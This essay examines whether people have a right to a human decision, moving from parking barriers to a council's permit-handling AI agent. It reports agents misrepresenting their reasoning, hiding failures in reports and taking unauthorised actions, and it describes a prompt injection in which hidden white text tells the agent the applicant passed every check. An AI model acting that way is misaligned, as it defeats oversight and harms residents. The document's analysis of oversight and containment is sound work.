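Human decisions take time, and much of the harm from the delay falls on the person waiting. Someone entitled to a benefit who waits a year for it has gone without it for that year, much as if the agency had wrongly refused her. If software could give a reliable answer at once, a right to a human decision would prolong this harm for everyone in the queue. Coglianese notes that some people already wait years for American agencies to decide their cases.

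Nevada planned to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). The software would draft a recommendation from the hearing transcript and evidence, and a human referee would sign or revise it. A faster ruling could matter a great deal to a claimant with no income. But a referee with five minutes cannot read much of the evidence herself, so the software might in effect decide the case even though a human signs the ruling.

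Speed is a weaker argument for automating penalties, since nobody is eager to receive one.

### The same rule for everyone

The argument from equality is that similar cases deserve the same treatment. An official who can make exceptions will make them for some people and not for others in the same position, so a fixed rule treats people more equally.

Access to a human can be unequal. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites keeping human service while everyone else deals with machines, and uses legal services and content moderation as case studies. If a parking operator let only drivers with a solicitor's letter speak to a manager, its exceptions would mostly help people who could already afford the charge.

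Defenders of human judgement reply that a rule can also treat different cases alike. The software's data may show only which group a person belongs to. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a risk score when deciding whether an offender could safely live in the community, but could not make it the deciding factor. The court cautioned that such scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.

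Huq thinks this objection has some merit when a decision is about what someone has done. Suppose 95% of the cars left at a site after midnight have no permit, and the operator charges all of them without checking. The operator would be right 95% of the time, but drivers with a permit would pay the same as drivers without one, so the charge would give nobody a reason to get a permit. Software could fix this by checking each plate against the list of permits. The objection is therefore to the kind of evidence used, and it applies equally to a person who relies on the same statistic.

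### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. At a minimum, he means software that does not rely on flawed training data and meets its industry's common performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality.

Suppose a camera wrongly charges 200 drivers and ten appeal. If drivers have a right to a human decision, a reviewer may clear those ten, but a right to sound software would let one driver force the operator to fix the camera and review all 200 charges. This is why Huq argues that governments should spend their limited resources on audits and testing.

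Huq's proposal is less developed than his criticism. He doesn't say exactly when software would meet the standard, and a driver with one wrongful charge cannot easily prove that a whole system is faulty. Even a well-calibrated system makes some mistakes, and Huq says a mistake does not by itself show that the system wronged anyone. He compares this to criminal courts, which accept a small risk of convicting innocent people. But convicted people can appeal, and it would be hard to tell Catherine Taylor that she had no complaint because the software was usually right.

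Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, would combine regulation of AI systems with an individual right to challenge their decisions, modelled on due process. This seems better than choosing between the two, because audits find faults that affect many people, while a challenge can correct a mistake in one person's case. Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that Europe's right has failed on all counts, but still wants the law to find other ways to support human agency rather than rely on humans in the loop alone.

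Huq also limits where machines should be used, which narrows the dispute considerably. He would not use them where there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. On that view, software should not decide whether a driver's excuse is good enough, however well it predicts what a clerk would say. Australia's proposed automated "evaluative determinations" could easily fall outside these limits too.

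### What do people want?

Public opinion matters partly because new rights need support. Shany (2023) examines how advocates have justified new human rights, and lists broad political support alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) offers some early evidence from the UK. The research company ran online discussions about three uses of algorithms for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in April and May 2021. The 32 people who completed them rated their trust in each use from 1 to 10.

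| Use | What the software did | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Scored video interviews to pick candidates for the next stage | 3.9 |
| Policing | Predicted where and when an area would need officers | 4.7 |
| Parking | Checked number plates for a permit or online payment, and alerted a warden | 7.5 |

Participants trusted the software less when they thought a bad outcome was more likely or would do more harm. Many doubted that a computer could judge a job applicant as well as a person could. Parking seemed familiar and low-risk, but a warden still visited the car, looked for a paper ticket and issued any penalty. The 7.5 therefore does not measure trust in automatic charges. One participant who trusted the parking system warned that it could easily become one with no human element.

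In group discussions run by BritainThinks, participants gave high priority to knowing whom to contact if something went wrong. That fits a system where people handle exceptions better than one where they check every decision in advance. However, BritainThinks was studying what information the government should publish, and did not ask participants to choose between the two. It also recruited a deliberately varied group rather than a representative one, and opinions may have changed since chatbots became widely used.

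People's behavior is also mixed evidence of whether they accept automated decisions. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city did so under community pressure, and people found far fewer bad pipes without the tool. But Coglianese reports that eBay customers who use its automated system for settling disputes are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. People may accept software decisions about a disputed purchase but still want a say in decisions about their drinking water.

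### Two drivers without a permit

Suppose a resident's parking permit expired at midnight, and at eight the next morning the barrier won't open for her. The software accurately detected that she has no permit, but turning her away seems petty.

Her case is foreseeable. If a council issues 3,650 annual permits, about ten expire every day, and some people will forget to renew. A clerk who judged each case might forgive a polite resident and refuse a rude one. Under a better rule, the barrier would keep opening for 14 days after a permit expires, and the resident would get a reminder. This would help residents who never think to complain, though it would also give a little free parking to people who have moved away.

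The new rule only moves the deadline, and someone will always miss it. A resident who missed the 14 days because she was in hospital needs a clerk who can make an exception by backdating the renewal and cancelling any charge, but she does not need a person to decide every time she reaches the barrier.

Suppose a driver without a permit arrives at a hospital's staff car park with a passenger who is struggling to breathe. The software is again right that the driver has no permit, but this time the passenger could die if it refuses entry. An attendant would surely let them in, but only after answering the intercom and listening to the explanation. An emergency button that raises the arm at once would be faster, so for admission, a better rule works better than having a person decide. Some people will abuse the button, so the operator should record each use and have a clerk look into repeated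 ones.

The charge is different. Suppose the passenger turns out to have had a panic attack, and the driver stays with her for six hours. Under the operator's rule, drivers pay nothing in an emergency. Someone has to judge whether the driver reasonably believed there was an emergency and whether it was reasonable to stay so long. Software could cancel the charge whenever the hospital confirms an emergency admission, but a person should decide the doubtful cases, so that the driver can give her account and the clerk can show mercy.

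An emergency button would not help if a burst water main flooded the street and left the car park as the only way out. An attendant who saw the queue would understand the problem immediately, and could raise the arm for everyone if the operator had allowed her to break the rule.

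## What changes when the decider is an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a task and carries it out by operating other software. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, so one that decides cases needs tighter limits on its powers than a barrier does. Having a person approve every action takes a lot of time, and people soon stop paying attention to what they approve. A council or company can instead leave easily reversed decisions to the agent, use fixed rules to check its output, and keep the other decisions for staff.

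Suppose a council uses an agent to handle residents' parking permits. A resident emails a request and attaches her tenancy agreement. The agent reads both and looks up the address in the council's records. It can grant, refuse or cancel a permit. If its decision takes effect before a clerk assesses the case, the decision is fully automated, just as it would be at an unattended barrier.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of control that a model can have over a program. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses which route the program takes. At the third, it chooses which tools to use, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, which the paper calls "fully autonomous", it writes and runs new code. The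 permit agent is at the fourth level, because developers wrote its functions and the model chooses when to use them. The agent can therefore make fully automated decisions without being fully autonomous in the paper's sense.

### Four differences from a barrier

A barrier can only raise its arm or leave it down, while the permit agent can combine its functions in ways nobody planned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been somebody else's. A permit agent could likewise confuse two J. Smiths on one street. The council could test for that once somebody had thought of it, but Mitchell and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that no test can cover every sequence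 of actions, because developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions.

An agent may also give different answers to the same application. Plate-reading software normally reads a given photograph the same way each time, but a language model's answer can vary. If the agent wrongly grants a weak application one time in ten, and its answers are independent, someone who submits it five times has a 41% chance of getting a permit. An honest resident who gets an unlucky refusal may not know it's worth trying again. People are inconsistent too, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that mood, hunger and lack of sleep do not affect agents.

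An applicant can also influence the agent through what she writes. A driver can tape over a letter on her number plate, but she can't give the barrier instructions. An applicant could add a line to her tenancy agreement, in white text on a white background, telling the agent that she has passed every check. The clerk wouldn't see the line, but the model would process it with the rest of the document. This attack is called prompt injection.

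Developers have made such attacks much harder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three of Anthropic's models with an automated check, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its check. The test covered only those 72 attacks, and a fraudster could invent others or forge a tenancy agreement instead.

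Finally, the agent's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. If a barrier stays shut, the log shows that the software read AB12 CDF and did not find it on the list. The permit agent can write a fluent explanation for refusing a resident, perhaps that her tenancy agreement has expired. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasoning that did not match what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. The council could test the explanation by running the same application with a current agreement. If the agent still refused, the expired agreement could not have been the whole reason. The council would need to repeat the test several times because the agent's answers vary.

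### Why not approve every action?

Suppose the agent handles 200 applications a day and takes 15 actions on each, such as opening a record or sending an email. A clerk who spent 20 seconds approving each action would need nearly 17 hours. In the same time, she could decide all 200 applications herself, at five minutes each. She could also approve many of the actions, such as opening a council tax record, without considering whether the resident should get a permit.

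People supervise agents less closely on more complex tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined tool calls, the requests an agent makes to other software. People appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

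Programmers already face this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. They accepted 93% of its permission requests in an earlier count and 97% in the one Anthropic published in August 2026. Like a clerk's override rate, these figures do not by themselves show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presented for approval. A permit clerk might similarly pay more attention to one complete application than to 15 separate requests.

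Anthropic also commissioned an experiment to test whether people would notice a dangerous request. A research company gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task, and partway through replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a language model that can block an agent's action before it happens.

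| | The check blocked the command | The check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

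These figures may exaggerate how badly people do at work. The testers used a practice environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Testers who got through more than 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. Even so, a council that planned to rely on a clerk's approvals would need evidence that she does far better than the testers did.

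In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the automated check missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. At the council, a resident who writes "please sort out my old permit" may want to renew it, but an automated check might treat her words as consent to cancel it. Anthropic says its check should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

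### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with agents, they approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%. Newer users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), and experienced users in about 9%.

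In Baum and Laux's terms, these users were moving from a constitutive role to a corrective one. Anthropic takes the interruptions as evidence that experienced users still actively monitor the agent. That is plausible, but the figures do not show how many harmful actions users missed. Some interruptions also had little to do with safety. In 17% of a large sample, the user stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

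Agents are also working alone for longer, at least on the biggest tasks. Half of Claude Code's turns last about 45 seconds or less, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic thinks its models could handle more independence than users give them.

Across the other companies' agents that Anthropic examined, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model made these classifications, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. But if an agent cancels a parking permit overnight, the resident may find a penalty on her windscreen in the morning. A programmer also has a reason to watch the agent because he is waiting for the result, whereas there may be nobody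 at the council following a particular application.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Testing cannot cover everything an agent may do, and a reviewer who sees only the finished work will miss some errors, so somebody has to supervise the agent while it runs. That requires attention, knowledge of the job, and an understanding of what the agent has already done. People lose all three as they leave more of the work to the agent, which is consistent with Bainbridge's irony of automation.

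The problem could also reinforce itself. Developers often train models on human feedback and may treat a user's approval as a sign of good work. If tired clerks approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, later versions of the agent may produce more of them, making mistakes even harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate the results a search engine gives them but are supposed to authorise the actions an agent takes, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's usage figures suggest that experienced users change how they supervise, but its experiment suggests that people who keep approving requests one by one get worse at it within a session.

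The evidence also weakens the case for relying mainly on better support for human overseers. If people's attention fades so quickly, an organisation may gain more from adding an automated check than from improving the clerk's screen. Mitchell and colleagues do recommend automated checks, but only to supplement human review, and only for properties that don't require judgement.

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They reviewed research and products against 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code could get around such a block in a way that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues found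 many foreseeable harms from giving up control completely and no clear benefit.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error. The example supports keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but most decisions are far less dangerous, and a permit office could not do that much checking.

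Supporters of full autonomy say it could help explain human intelligence and compensate for human error. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which might be fully autonomous, would help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which can provide much of the benefit while people still set the limits.

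The paper makes a good case for limits, but it does not measure how much harm agents cause at each level of autonomy. The level alone is also a poor guide to danger. A fully autonomous agent on an isolated test computer may be unable to harm anyone, while the permit agent, one level lower, could cancel every permit in the borough using functions the council gave it. The council should therefore limit what the agent can do to residents, as well as its ability to write code.

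In several incidents that came to light in 2026, AI laboratories' own agents took actions that nobody had authorised. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that after published incidents of this kind, an organisation cannot excuse harm by calling its agent unpredictable. It also argues that a responsible official could not deploy an agent without limiting its authority and being able to withdraw that authority. The paper promotes its authors' own system for doing this, but a council can apply the principle without that system.

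### Limiting the permit agent

"Bounded autonomy" means specifying what an agent may do without approval. The council could divide the permit work like this:

| Action | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing document | The agent | Two requests, then a clerk takes over |
| Grant a permit | The agent, if fixed rules confirm that the resident qualifies | One per address and 60 a day |
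| Waive a fee | The agent for small amounts, otherwise a clerk | £20 per resident |
| Refuse a permit | A clerk, unless a fixed rule settles the matter | Only on listed grounds, such as an address outside the zone |
| Cancel a permit | A clerk | None by the agent |

The fixed rules are in ordinary software, separate from the agent. To grant a permit, the agent submits the resident's name, address and number plate. The software checks that the address is in the zone, that the name matches the council's records and that nobody there already has a permit. It doesn't process the email, so instructions hidden there cannot influence it directly. Anthropic designed its automated check on the same principle. The check ignores the agent's own messages, so they cannot cause it to allow a bad action.

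These rules depend on the quality of the records behind them. A lodger whose name isn't on the council's records would need a clerk, even if her evidence was perfect, and a fraudster who used a real resident's name and address might pass.

The agent can grant parking permits but not cancel them, because a wrongful grant takes up a space until somebody notices, while a wrongful cancellation can leave a resident with a penalty. The council should enforce this limit through the agent's access rights. If it only tells the agent "never cancel a permit", the agent may misinterpret the instruction, or text written by an applicant may override it. The council also needs to block actions that have the same effect as cancelling, such as changing a permit's expiry date to yesterday or replacing its number plate.

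A limit on refusals also needs care, because an agent that is not allowed to refuse an application might keep asking for more evidence until the resident gives up. Handing the case to a clerk after two requests prevents this.

The limits on value and number contain the damage from mistakes that the rules miss. If somebody finds a way past the rules on Friday night, the agent can grant at most 120 permits over the weekend, and a clerk can cancel them on Monday. A fraudster could use up the daily limit and delay honest residents, but the limit of one permit per address makes that harder.

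Unusual cases go to a clerk, and the agent can refer some of them itself. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. The council should therefore add referral triggers that don't depend on the agent noticing a problem, such as an unfamiliar type of document or a mismatch with the council's records. It could also run each application twice and refer any that get different answers. This would catch some of the agent's inconsistent decisions, but not a mistake that it makes every time.

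If these limits send 30 of the 200 daily applications to a clerk and each takes her five minutes, she spends two and a half hours a day on them. Approving every action would take her nearly 17 hours. She also sees the whole application and its evidence in one place. The council would still need the general safeguards for unreviewed decisions, especially checks on a random sample of the agent's grants.

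### Can the council explain a refusal?

An agent's refusal may be hard to justify legally if nobody can explain how the model reached it. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) published draft guidelines on 21 April 2026 about explaining automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The AP would expect a personal explanation to cover the data used, the weight of each factor and how the data led to the outcome.

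Explaining a decision is feasible when it follows a short list of rules but much harder when a language model makes it. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports the view of the Dutch data protection authority (AP) that no technique yet seems able to explain opaque models well enough for this purpose. Before using such a model, an organisation would have to establish whether it could meet its duty to explain.

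The AP also rejects relying on a model's own explanation of its decision. A model that outputs "3" as the square root of 9 can add that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but does not describe how the model produced it. In the same way, the permit agent could give a good reason for a refusal even if that reason played no part in the decision.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq conclude that, under the draft, lawful automated decisions may be "practically impossible" with an opaque language model, but they think organisations can still explain a good deal. The law does not generally require a perfect technical reconstruction, and an organisation can describe the data, its policies, the model version, the tests it ran and the opportunities for human review.

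For an EU decision covered by Article 22, that may not be enough. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of how the system actually used the person's data, but a council's policy describes only what the agent was supposed to do. The council could instead tell the resident how different evidence would have changed the result, but the AP considers current techniques for doing this insufficient on their own to explain a decision.

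The AP could still soften its position. It closed the consultation on 26 May and said in its notice for a CPDP conference workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, that the guidance would follow later in the year. Many permit refusals may also be too minor for Article 22 to apply.

The council can avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to read documents and automatically refusing applications only under fixed rules. Suppose the model finds that a tenancy agreement ended on 3 May, and a rule requires a current one. The council can tell the resident which date it used and which rule it applied, and a clerk can check the date by opening the document. If a resident has no tenancy agreement and sends a letter from her landlord instead, the rule doesn't cover her case, so a clerk should decide whether the letter is good enough.
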